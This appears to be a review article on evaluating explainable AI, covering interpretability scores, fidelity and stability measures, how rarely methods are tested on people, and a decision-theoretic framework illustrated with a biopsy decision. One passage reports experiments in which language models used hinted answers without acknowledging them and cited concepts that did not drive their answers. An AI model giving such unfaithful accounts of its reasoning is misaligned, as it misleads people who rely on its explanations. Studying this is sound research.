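# Human-centred evaluation of explainable AI: interpretability scores and the decisions people make

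## Whom interpretability scores are meant to serve

Explainable AI is research aimed at making the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Many current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and even the engineers who trained a network often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed many techniques for generating explanations, which are shown alongside a model's output to convey how or why the model produced it. They compare these techniques using interpretability scores, which are numbers intended to express how understandable a model or an explanation is.

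Different groups of people want explanations for different reasons. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, list developers, regulators, business owners, direct users and the people whom a system's outputs affect. They argue that an engineer hunting for a bug may insist on an explanation that describes the model accurately, while a lay user of a decision aid may accept a less accurate one if it is shorter. The decision maker is the person who sees a model's output and chooses what to do. An interpretability score is useful to her if it identifies the explanations that help her choose well.

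### A physician, a risk score and a biopsy

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a physician's decision to work out what an explanation can be worth. The physician suspects that a patient has a serious disease and must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. She has a radiograph, the patient's history, what she noticed in the examination room, and a risk score, which is a computer vision model's estimate from the radiograph of the probability that the disease is present. She learns whether it is present only if she orders the biopsy, so she can find out that a biopsy was unnecessary but not that she was wrong to decline one.

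The dilemma is common in breast cancer screening. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) report in *IAIA-BL* that most biopsies after screening are benign, that radiologists often disagree about difficult images, and that the standard practice is to recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy.

Besides the risk score, the physician might receive one of several kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input feature a weight for its part in the output. On a radiograph, it is a heatmap that colours the regions that raised the score. Two widely used techniques are SHAP, which divides the output among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and LIME, which varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have given a different output,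 such as a similar shadow with a smoother edge and a low risk score. The physician might instead see past patients with similar images, along with their diagnoses. A short rule list gives a few if-then statements, such as "if the patient is above a certain age and the lesion is above a certain size, the risk is high". If the adviser is a language model, it can write out its reasoning step by step before the recommendation.

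Most of these explanations concern the one patient the clinician is seeing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, call such explanations local and call explanations of how the whole model works global. They cite evidence that domain experts rely more on global explanations, since a clinician can often judge a patient from the raw data and mainly wants to know how the model behaves overall. Yet almost all the studies they surveyed offered local explanations.

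### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The rule list the physician reads might be the model itself, or it might be a few rules that someone fitted to imitate the actual model, a neural network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that serious decisions require models that are interpretable in themselves. An explanation added afterwards cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. It can also give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example comes from criminal justice, where models predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. A model may use only age and criminal history, but because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation that uses race can reproduce its predictions fairly well. A judge who read that imitation would wrongly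 believe that the model uses race. The imitation lacks fidelity (many papers call it faithfulness), which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is a separate property that measures how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

Readable models can predict as well as opaque ones. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program widely used in American courts that takes more than 130 inputs. That result concerns tabular data, and readable models are harder to build for radiographs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible but note that nobody knows how to build one to replace some kinds of model, including large language models, so added explanations are often the only tool. As a compromise,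 Barnett and colleagues built a network for mammograms that compares the edge of a lesion with prototypical edges from its training images and computes its prediction from those comparisons, so the radiologist sees the same comparison the network used. A first attempt at this approach was highly accurate but used medically irrelevant parts of the image, and a radiologist had to mark the relevant areas on 30 images to help correct it.

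A model's written reasoning is a doubtful account of how it reached its answer, even though it looks like the most readable kind of explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, usually adopted such answers but acknowledged them only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues add that such tests can overstate the problem. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning, and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the written steps as a true account of how the model reached its answer.

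A study of medical questions supports the same conclusion, with a caveat. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions from a medical licensing benchmark and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answers. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The other concepts may still have played a part, because when three findings all point to the same diagnosis, removing one should change nothing. Deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones, as one would expect if easy cases contain several clues.

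High fidelity would not be enough for the physician either. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *XALIGN* that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, or be perfectly stable and still give its reader little information.

### From a score to a better decision

Researchers score explanations because they expect good ones to help people. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, or working understanding, of the AI system, which lets them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. Adding the score at the start gives this argument four links.

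1. A higher score means that people understand the model better.
2. People who understand the model better follow its advice more often when it is right.
3. They also reject its advice more often when it is wrong.
4. Following and rejecting advice in this way leads to better outcomes.

Each link is an empirical claim, and any of them can fail while the others hold. The first link would fail, for example, if a rule list scored high for brevity but still confused the physician because one of its rules used a measurement she didn't know.

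Failures of the second and third have established names. Overreliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A physician may distrust a model and have to use it anyway, or trust it and never check it. Counting how often she agrees with the model is also not enough to assess her reliance. Suppose the model is right about 90 patients in 100. If she accepts all its advice, she never underrelies and gets 90 patients right, but she also repeats all ten errors.

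Testing the two links separately makes sense because an explanation can help with one and harm the other. If a heatmap only makes the recommendation more persuasive, the physician will accept more good advice and more bad advice. She may also understand the model well and know exactly which region raised the risk score, but still be unable to tell whether the shadow there is a tumour.

Advice based on a risk score can also be right even when the patient turns out not to have the disease. Suppose a guideline recommends a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 2%, and a model accurately estimates the risk at 10%. Nine out of ten such biopsies will come back benign, but the advice to perform them was sound every time. An experimenter therefore has to define what counts as good advice before counting anyone's errors.

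A more accurate belief may also leave the decision unchanged. An explanation might help the physician see that a patient's risk is nearer 10% than 30%, but she would order the biopsy either way because both figures are above the 2% threshold.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of testing explanations into three levels, based on how closely the test resembles the real task. Researchers still use these levels.

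Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. In the biopsy case, physicians would decide about patients with and without the explanation, and researchers would compare the quality of their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans would have helped. Because such studies are slow and take up scarce experts' time, a researcher may shorten the task and still count the study as application-grounded, provided the participants are domain experts.

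Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, often laypeople, on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and a new input, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. This costs less, allows larger samples, and suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure.

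Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list or features with a non-zero weight. Most interpretability scores are of this sort, though their formulas vary a good deal.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered formal measures most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models, or the property, with people. For example, a researcher may report that a new method gives sparser models than its rivals, assuming earlier experiments showed that sparsity was the right thing to measure. They also allowed formal measures when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They asked that the claim match the test, so anyone who claims a method helps with a particular application should test it in that application or in a closely related experiment.

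A formal measure supports none of the four links without that earlier validation. A simplified task can show whether people understand a model, or how lay participants handle right and wrong advice. But finding out whether physicians make better decisions about biopsies requires studying physicians. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested novices.

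### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many papers in the field meet even the weakest version of this demand. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, and found 18,254 papers and preprints from about a decade whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "explainable AI". A second search kept the 253 that also mentioned something like a human experiment, user evaluation or interview. Three people gave each of these a 1 if it tested its method on humans in any way and a 0 otherwise. Papers that only compared a model's output with labels supplied by humans, or only claimed that a method was explainable by design, scored 0. Sixteen papers were off topic, 109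 scored 0 and 128 scored 1. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,000 or so papers that the second search excluded, but counted them as having no human test. That search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "trial", "evaluation" or "feedback", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" or "twelve radiologists". *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers from healthcare alone, which is unlikely to account for nearly two thirds of all the human testing in the field. The large total also includes papers that never aimed to help a user, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery.

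Moshkovitz and colleagues got a higher figure by examining the papers' contents. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and its answers agreed with their own on 88% of a small sample. They found that 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. An older review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five evaluated with users. Between a tenth and a fifth is therefore a better estimate than 0.7% for papers at the main AI conferences. Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection that their search had missed studies, and note that even if it had missed nine out of ten, the share would rise only to 7%.

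The 128 papers that passed were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly defective. Answers to such questions do not test any of the four links.

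## How interpretability scores are calculated

Most interpretability scores measure size, fidelity or stability, and some researchers combine several measures by adding them. Counterfactual explanations have their own measures, such as the number of input features they change. The features that researchers find inside networks also have their own measures.

### Size

The simplest scores count the parts of a model that a person has to read. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, the score is usually the number of nonzero coefficients. For a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, it is usually the number of nodes, meaning questions and end points. For a set of rules, *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (Margot and Luta, 2020) adds up the conditions in all the rules. The rule "If the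 patient is over 60 and the lesion is over 15 mm, the risk is high" has two conditions, so five such rules would score ten.

This sum counts the conditions across all the rules, so 100 rules with one condition each are as simple as one rule with 100 conditions, which Margot and Luta concede is debatable. The sum also ignores what the conditions are about, so a condition on a patient's age counts the same as one on an enzyme the reader has never heard of.

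Counts are hard to compare across different kinds of model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, using the sparsity of linear models and the size of trees as proxies for interpretability. They compared the methods mainly on predictive performance, because they saw no objective way to decide, for example, whether a tree with 20 nodes is easier to read than an equation with 20 coefficients.

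### Fidelity

Researchers usually test fidelity by deleting the features an explanation marks as important and measuring how far the model's output falls. Suppose a network gives a radiograph a risk score of 0.90, and a heatmap ranks three regions of the image by importance. A researcher blanks out the regions one by one, from most to least important, and records the score each time. She then repeats the test on the original image in reverse order.

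| Regions blanked out | Score, most important first | Score, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the middle column the score has fallen by 0, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, an average drop of 0.425. In the right-hand column the average drop is 0.2375. A faithful heatmap should give a large average drop in the middle column and a small one in the right-hand column, so the gap between them, here 0.1875, is also a measure of faithfulness. If a heatmap ranked the regions at random, the gap would be zero on average. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses a common variant in which the researcher also starts from an empty image and puts the regions back.

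Another measure, infidelity, applies to feature attributions. The researcher randomly changes the input many times. Each time, she adds up the attribution weights of the features she changed to get the predicted drop in the model's output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

Two more measures apply to explanations that only name a few features. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output drops after deleting the named features, and higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it drops after deleting all the other features, and lower is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two measures.

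For example, a hypothetical model assigns a risk of 0.80 to any patient who has a large lesion with an irregular edge, or who is over 60 and has calcium deposits. It assigns 0.10 to everyone else. One patient has all four findings. The researcher deletes a finding by replacing it with an ordinary value, such as a smooth edge or an age of 50.

| Findings the explanation names | Risk without them | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only them | Sufficiency |
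|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and calcium | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Edge and size | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Each explanation gets the best possible result on one measure and the worst on the other. The first includes half of each of the two reasons for the high risk, so deleting its findings removes both reasons, but its findings alone would not have raised the risk. The second includes all of one reason and none of the other, so its findings alone would have raised the risk, but deleting them leaves the other reason in place.

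A feature attribution might instead divide the rise from 0.10 to 0.80 equally among the four findings, giving each a weight of 0.175. These weights predict a drop of 0.35 when any two findings are deleted, but deleting edge and size causes no drop, and deleting edge and calcium causes a drop of 0.70. No set of four fixed weights could correctly predict the effect of every deletion, because the effect of each finding depends on the others.

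Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a fidelity measure is not a neutral technical step and needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation. One of their cases is American lending law, which requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant has two separate problems, either of which would have led to refusal. A notice that fully describes one of them scores perfectly on sufficiency, but the lender will refuse her again if she fixes only that problem. Comprehensiveness is the better measure for her, while a regulator asking whether the stated reasons alone would have justified the refusal needs sufficiency.

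### How often fidelity measures disagree

These reversals also occur with real networks. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, scored several techniques for making heatmaps on 5,000 photographs. GradCAM builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank. SmoothGrad averages that sensitivity over noisy copies of the image. For one widely used image classifier, ResNet-50, the results included these:

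| Technique | Average drop (higher is better) | Gap (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |
| Random values | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |

Each technique comes first on one measure. GradCAM has the largest gap, but its average drop is barely better than that of random values. This is probably because blanking out almost any part of a photograph soon produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, so the network's output falls whether or not the missing part mattered. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls such unnatural inputs the main drawback of deletion tests. The gap is less affected because the damage occurs in both orders of deletion.

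Across all their networks and techniques, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the average drop and the gap, and almost none (-0.06) between the average drop and infidelity. The gap and infidelity agreed moderately, with a correlation of -0.44. A negative correlation means agreement here because low infidelity is good.

Li and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer. They painted patches onto images and trained networks that had to use the patches to predict correctly, so a faithful heatmap should highlight the patches. All three techniques scored at least 0.998 out of 1, which shows that they can find an obvious cause but does not help anyone choose between them.

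Later work reports the same problem on a larger scale. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) applied 20 measures to 17 techniques across different networks and types of data, for a total of 7,560 combinations. It warns that conflicting measures make rankings unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the technique ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another, and advises researchers to use several measures and report where they disagree.

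Different explanations can also receive similar scores. In one comparison in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), two techniques identified different database columns as most important to a model but had nearly the same fidelity.

### Stability

An explanation that changes whenever someone retrains the model is hard to learn from. To measure how stable a model's rules are, Margot and Luta train the model twice on separate samples of the same data and count the rules that appear both times. They use the Dice-Sørensen index, which doubles that count and divides it by the total number of rules in the two sets. If the first run gives five rules, the second gives seven, and three appear in both, the index is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

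Two runs almost never produce exactly the same cut-off, such as 14.2 mm, so Margot and Luta first sort the values of each feature into a few bins and treat cut-offs in the same bin as equal. The index still compares only the wording of rules, so if a dataset records both the radius and the diameter of a lesion, two rules that pick out the same patients can count as different.

Other measures keep the model fixed and change the input slightly. A researcher adds a little noise to a radiograph, generates a new heatmap, and records how much it differs from the original. Average sensitivity is the mean difference over many such changes, and max-sensitivity is the largest difference.

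A heatmap that colours every image the same way is perfectly stable, so researchers also check that an explanation changes when it should. For example, they scramble the network's learned numbers. If the heatmap stays the same, it was not describing what the network had learned.

### Composite Interpretability

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared models that predict a product's star rating from the text of a review. To give each model a single interpretability score, they asked 20 experts to rank six models from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 (least) on simplicity, transparency and explainability. They divided each model's average ranking on a criterion by the highest average for that criterion, then multiplied each result by 0.2. They also divided each model's number of parameters, or learned numbers, by the largest in the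 group and multiplied that by 0.4. The sum of these values is the Composite Interpretability score, and a lower score means a more interpretable model.

The last column below shows the formula's results for the published figures. VADER is a fixed list of words and rules for judging whether a text is positive, and BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Model | Simplicity | Transparency | Explainability | Parameters | Published score | Score by the formula |
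|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.60 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Support vector machine | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 20,131 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 67,845 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.50 | 183.7 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For logistic regression, the three rankings contribute 0.2 × 1.55/4.60, 0.2 × 1.70/4.40 and 0.2 × 1.55/4.50, which add up to 0.21. The parameter term adds a negligible 0.4 × 3/183,700,000. For the neural network, the rankings contribute 0.174, 0.182 and 0.187, and the parameter term adds 0.00015, for a total of 0.54. The published scores for four of the models are slightly higher than the formula gives, but the order of the models is the same.

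The number of parameters has the largest weight in the formula, but it only distinguishes BERT from the other models. Atrey and colleagues divide every model's count by BERT's 183.7 million, so BERT receives the full 0.4 and every other model receives less than 0.001. The differences among the other five models therefore come almost entirely from the experts' opinions. BERT's score also depends on which other models are in the group. If the group had included a model with a thousand times as many parameters and the same rankings, BERT's score would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.60.

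Many systems in the study chain several components together, and Atrey and colleagues add up the components' scores. They also assign scores to the methods that turn text into numbers, based on common perceptions in the field. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, gets 0.50. A neural network gets 0.57, so one that takes TF-IDF values as input scores 0.50 + 0.57 = 1.07. By this measure, it is less interpretable than BERT, which has about 2,700 times as many parameters.

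Unlike a plain count, the score draws on human judgement, but the experts judged models in general. They did not have to predict an output or make a decision with any of the models.

### Interpretability scores for rules

Margot and Luta's interpretability score, later abbreviated to IPS, is a weighted sum of accuracy, stability and simplicity. In their experiments, each has a weight of one third. Accuracy is how much the model improves on a naive guess, such as always predicting the average. They measure stability with the stability index. Simplicity is the smallest total number of conditions among the models being compared, divided by the model's own total.

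When accuracy is part of the interpretability score, better predictions can raise a model's score even if its rules are no easier to read. Margot and Luta defend including accuracy on the grounds that it justifies confidence in the model.

They also warn that the score has meaning only within the set of models being compared. In their results on computer performance data, Node Harvest scored 0.56 and a regression tree scored 0.52. The Covering Algorithm had the shortest rules, so the other models' simplicity was measured against it. Judging from the published averages, leaving out the Covering Algorithm would raise the tree's simplicity from 0.14 to roughly 0.56 and Node Harvest's from 0.04 to roughly 0.16. The tree would then have the higher overall score, about 0.66 to Node Harvest's 0.60, although neither model had changed.

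*SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) introduced two successors to this score, along with a rule-learning method also called SR4-Fit. Higher values are better on both scores. The Rule Understandability Score excludes accuracy and gives a weight of one third each to stability, the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. Fewer rules and conditions raise the score. The enhanced interpretability score (E-IPS) adds predictive performance as a fourth component and gives each component a weight of one quarter.

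Murali Krishnan and Hougen used the Rule Understandability Score on models that predict which party will win a seat in the US House of Representatives. SR4-Fit scored highest, at 0.699. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.489, while a single decision tree scored only 0.251. This is surprising because people usually consider a single tree readable and a forest opaque.

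The published counts of rules and conditions explain the result. These are the averages for the smallest of the election datasets, with and without the parties' shares of the vote in earlier elections:

| Data | Model | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vote shares | Random forest | 86 | 1.9 |
| With vote shares | Single tree | 10 | 4.4 |
| Without vote shares | Random forest | 90 | 2.0 |
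| Without vote shares | Single tree | 254 | 11.0 |

Both models had stability close to zero, so the other two components determined which scored higher. With vote shares, the tree had the fewest but longest rules, the forest had the most but shortest, and the two effects cancelled out. Applying the formula to the published averages for all four datasets with vote shares gives about 0.33 for the forest and 0.35 for the tree. Without vote shares, the single tree had to grow much larger, and the scores are about 0.62 for the forest and 0.17 for the tree. The forest's overall lead comes from the datasets without vote shares.

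The average number of conditions per rule is a poor measure of how hard a forest is to follow. In a single tree, each case reaches one end point, so a reader has to check only one rule, even if it has eleven conditions. In a forest, every tree contributes to the prediction, so the reader has to find all the rules that apply and combine them. The E-IPS does not settle whether the tree or the forest is easier to follow, because the single tree scores better on five of the eight election datasets but not on the other three.

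Rescaling also makes a model's score depend on which other models it is compared with. Murali Krishnan and Hougen rescale rule counts so that the model with the fewest rules gets 1 and the model with the most gets 0. Models with 10, 20 and 30 rules would get 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding a model with 1,010 rules would change those scores to 1, 0.99 and 0.98, almost eliminating the differences between them.

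Something similar happened when Murali Krishnan and Hougen predicted the parties' shares of the vote instead of the winner. The forest had 8,000 to 9,000 rules and scored 0.08, while the single tree rose to 0.60 and SR4-Fit to 0.94. The researchers attribute the rule-based methods' higher scores to the forest's poor result. A reader who saw only SR4-Fit's rise from 0.70 to 0.94 might think its rules had become easier to understand.

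Their experiments cover 15 datasets and involve no human participants. Margot and Luta did not test their score on people either, but they suggest a survey asking people how large a set of rules they would be willing to use. The survey could replace the comparison with other models.

### Agreement between LIME and SHAP

In *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025) propose a score that can compare models of any kind. They reason that if a model is interpretable, two techniques for explaining it should agree.

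The first technique, LIME, fits a simple model around one input and uses that model's coefficients as the weights. The second, SHAP, adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the output, and averages each feature's change over every possible order. In the invented example with two reasons for a high risk, SHAP gives each of the four findings 0.175.

Zhang and colleagues averaged each technique's weights over many cases and calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of averages, which is 1 if the sets are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Their data had 16 features for each of 6,471 bond issuers, 50 of which defaulted. Logistic regression scored 0.35, a decision tree 0.17, a random forest 0.14 and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, -0.02. They took the result as support for their method because it matched the usual view of which models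 are interpretable.

That support is weak because a single feature produces the top score. SHAP gave income growth an average weight of 23.5 in the logistic regression, and no other feature had a weight larger than 3.8 in either direction. Recalculating the score from the published weights without income growth gives about -0.49, which moves logistic regression from first place to last. Zhang and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP agreed on the direction of 3 features for XGBoost and 9 for logistic regression, but their published tables show agreement on 11 and 8, respectively.

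The reasoning behind the score is also doubtful. A logistic regression with 16 features consists of 16 coefficients and a constant, which anyone can read directly. If LIME and SHAP explain it differently, the cause is how the techniques work or how someone combined their results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither technique is robust on all data and that other datasets might lead to different conclusions.

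### Why fidelity needs a calculation

Despite these faults, formal scores are useful because they cost little to calculate and other researchers can repeat the calculations. A computer can compare thousands of combinations of techniques, networks and measures, which would otherwise require more radiologists than any team could recruit.

Fidelity also has to be calculated because people cannot see it. Barnett and colleagues' first mammogram network relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A faithful heatmap would have coloured those parts and looked wrong to a radiologist, whereas an unfaithful one that coloured the edge of the lesion would have looked right. Radiologists asked to pick the better heatmap would have picked the more plausible, unfaithful one, and the network's fault would have stayed hidden. Li and colleagues had human labels for their images and texts but left them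 out of their fidelity scores, because scoring against the labels would have measured agreement with human understanding.

Some composite scores combine two different qualities. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) rates clinical models partly on "feature importance clarity", which covers both how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether clinicians would expect those features. A model that relies on an unexpected feature and identifies it accurately would do well on the first and badly on the second. The paper infers its ratings from the models' documented designs and leaves measurement to future work.

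Fidelity tests are best used to reject bad explanations early. If a heatmap does no better than random values on several deletion measures, there is little reason to take up a physician's time with it. Passing is less informative. As *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, the correct attribution is usually unknown, so these measures allow only a rough comparison of techniques. They don't establish how faithful an explanation must be for a decision about a biopsy, and they can't show whether it will help the physician understand the network better.

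## What an explanation can be worth to a decision maker

An explanation is worth something to a physician only if it can improve her decision. Guo and colleagues build a procedure on this principle using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A researcher calculates how much anyone could gain from the information in a task, estimates how much of that information people already use, and then measures whether an explanation improves their decisions.

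### The parts of a decision problem

The researcher first has to specify five things. In the biopsy case they are:

- **State:** the fact that matters and that the physician does not know, which is whether the disease is present.
- **Actions:** the options open to her, which are to order the biopsy or not.
- **Utility:** a number for each combination of action and state. Guo and colleagues use 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy that does not, and 0.5 for no biopsy.
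- **Signal:** everything she sees before choosing, such as the radiograph, the risk score and an explanation.
- **Information model:** the probability of every combination of signal and state, such as how often patients with a certain kind of shadow have the disease. It includes the prior, which is the share of all patients who have it.

Only the difference in utility between the two actions affects the choice, so it does not matter that sending a sick patient home earns as much as sparing a healthy one. Subtracting 0.5 from both utilities for patients with the disease would reduce a missed case to 0 and a detected one to 0.5. Every policy would lose the same amount on average, so the comparisons between policies would not change.

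### What an ideal reader could gain

The calculation uses a hypothetical Bayesian agent who knows the information model exactly. She sees the signal, works out the probability of disease, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody with the same signal can do better on average, so her average utility is an upper limit for physicians, programs and teams of both.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A reader with no signal has to treat them all alike. Now suppose one feature of the radiograph splits the patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%.

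| Patients | Risk | Average utility of a biopsy | Utility of no biopsy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | No biopsy |
| Higher-risk half | 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 | Biopsy |
| Lower-risk half | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | No biopsy |

Without the feature, the best fixed choice is never to order a biopsy, which earns 0.50. With it, the ideal reader earns 0.70 on half the patients and 0.50 on the other half, or 0.60 on average. The value of information is the difference, 0.10.

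That value depends on the utilities as well as the feature. The expected utility of a biopsy equals the patient's risk, so a biopsy is the better choice whenever that risk exceeds the utility of no biopsy. With the 2% threshold common in breast cancer screening, the utility of no biopsy would be 0.02. A biopsy would then be the better choice for both groups, so the feature would be worth nothing. The feature is worth most, 0.15, when the threshold is 40%, because a reader who knew only the prior would then have no reason to prefer either choice for any patient.

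Guo and colleagues made the same calculation with real hospital records. Because the records contained chest radiographs, they chose heart dysfunction as the disease, used blood tests to establish who had it, and kept the biopsy as a hypothetical action. No two radiographs are identical, so a reader who learned from the recorded cases could appear to diagnose them perfectly from memory. They therefore grouped similar images and checked that the estimated gain held up on cases they had set aside. The ideal reader gained about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the value of the best fixed choice.

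### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

An explanation computed from the model's input and output cannot raise this ceiling, because the ideal reader already has the radiograph and the risk score and could work out the heatmap herself. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem David Blackwell published in the 1950s, which shows that processing a signal can never make it more useful for any decision. For the same reason, the ideal reader does not need the risk score if she can see everything the model used.

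Real physicians do not know how every pattern in a radiograph relates to disease. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of reader an explanation might help. One perceives the radiograph imperfectly, and may find it easier to relate a few highlighted regions to the disease than to interpret the whole image. The other forms sound beliefs but does not reliably act on them, and an explanation may help her recognise when to follow the model's recommendation. A reader who knows nothing about how the images or the model's outputs relate to the disease benefits only if the explanation contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the model is right.

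The theorem does not cover explanations that draw on other sources, such as a laboratory result that neither the physician nor the model had seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers an ideal decision maker who has her own information and also receives a signal from an AI. Access to the AI never makes her decisions worse, but it helps less if she is more expert or if the AI's information overlaps with her own.

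### Three values

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the features of each case. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's decisions do not yet capture. The behavioural value is how much showing people the explanation changes the quality of their decisions, on average.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 at higher risk and 100 at lower risk, physicians who see the radiograph and the risk score order biopsies for 80 of the higher-risk patients and 20 of the lower-risk ones. They find 58 cases, and their average utility is (58 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 200, or 0.54. When they also see a heatmap, they order biopsies for 90 higher-risk and 10 lower-risk patients and find 64 cases, which raises their average utility to 0.57.

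| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal reader with the features, minus ideal reader with only the prior | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | Ideal reader with the features, minus ideal reader with only the physicians' original decisions | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | Physicians with the heatmap, minus physicians without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

The heatmap produced half of the improvement that was still possible. Without the other two values, a researcher could not tell whether 0.03 was a good result.

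The theoretic value is an upper bound on what any explanation can be worth to a decision maker. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation used on that task (Hullman, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*). If this bound is small, researchers should test their explanations on another task.

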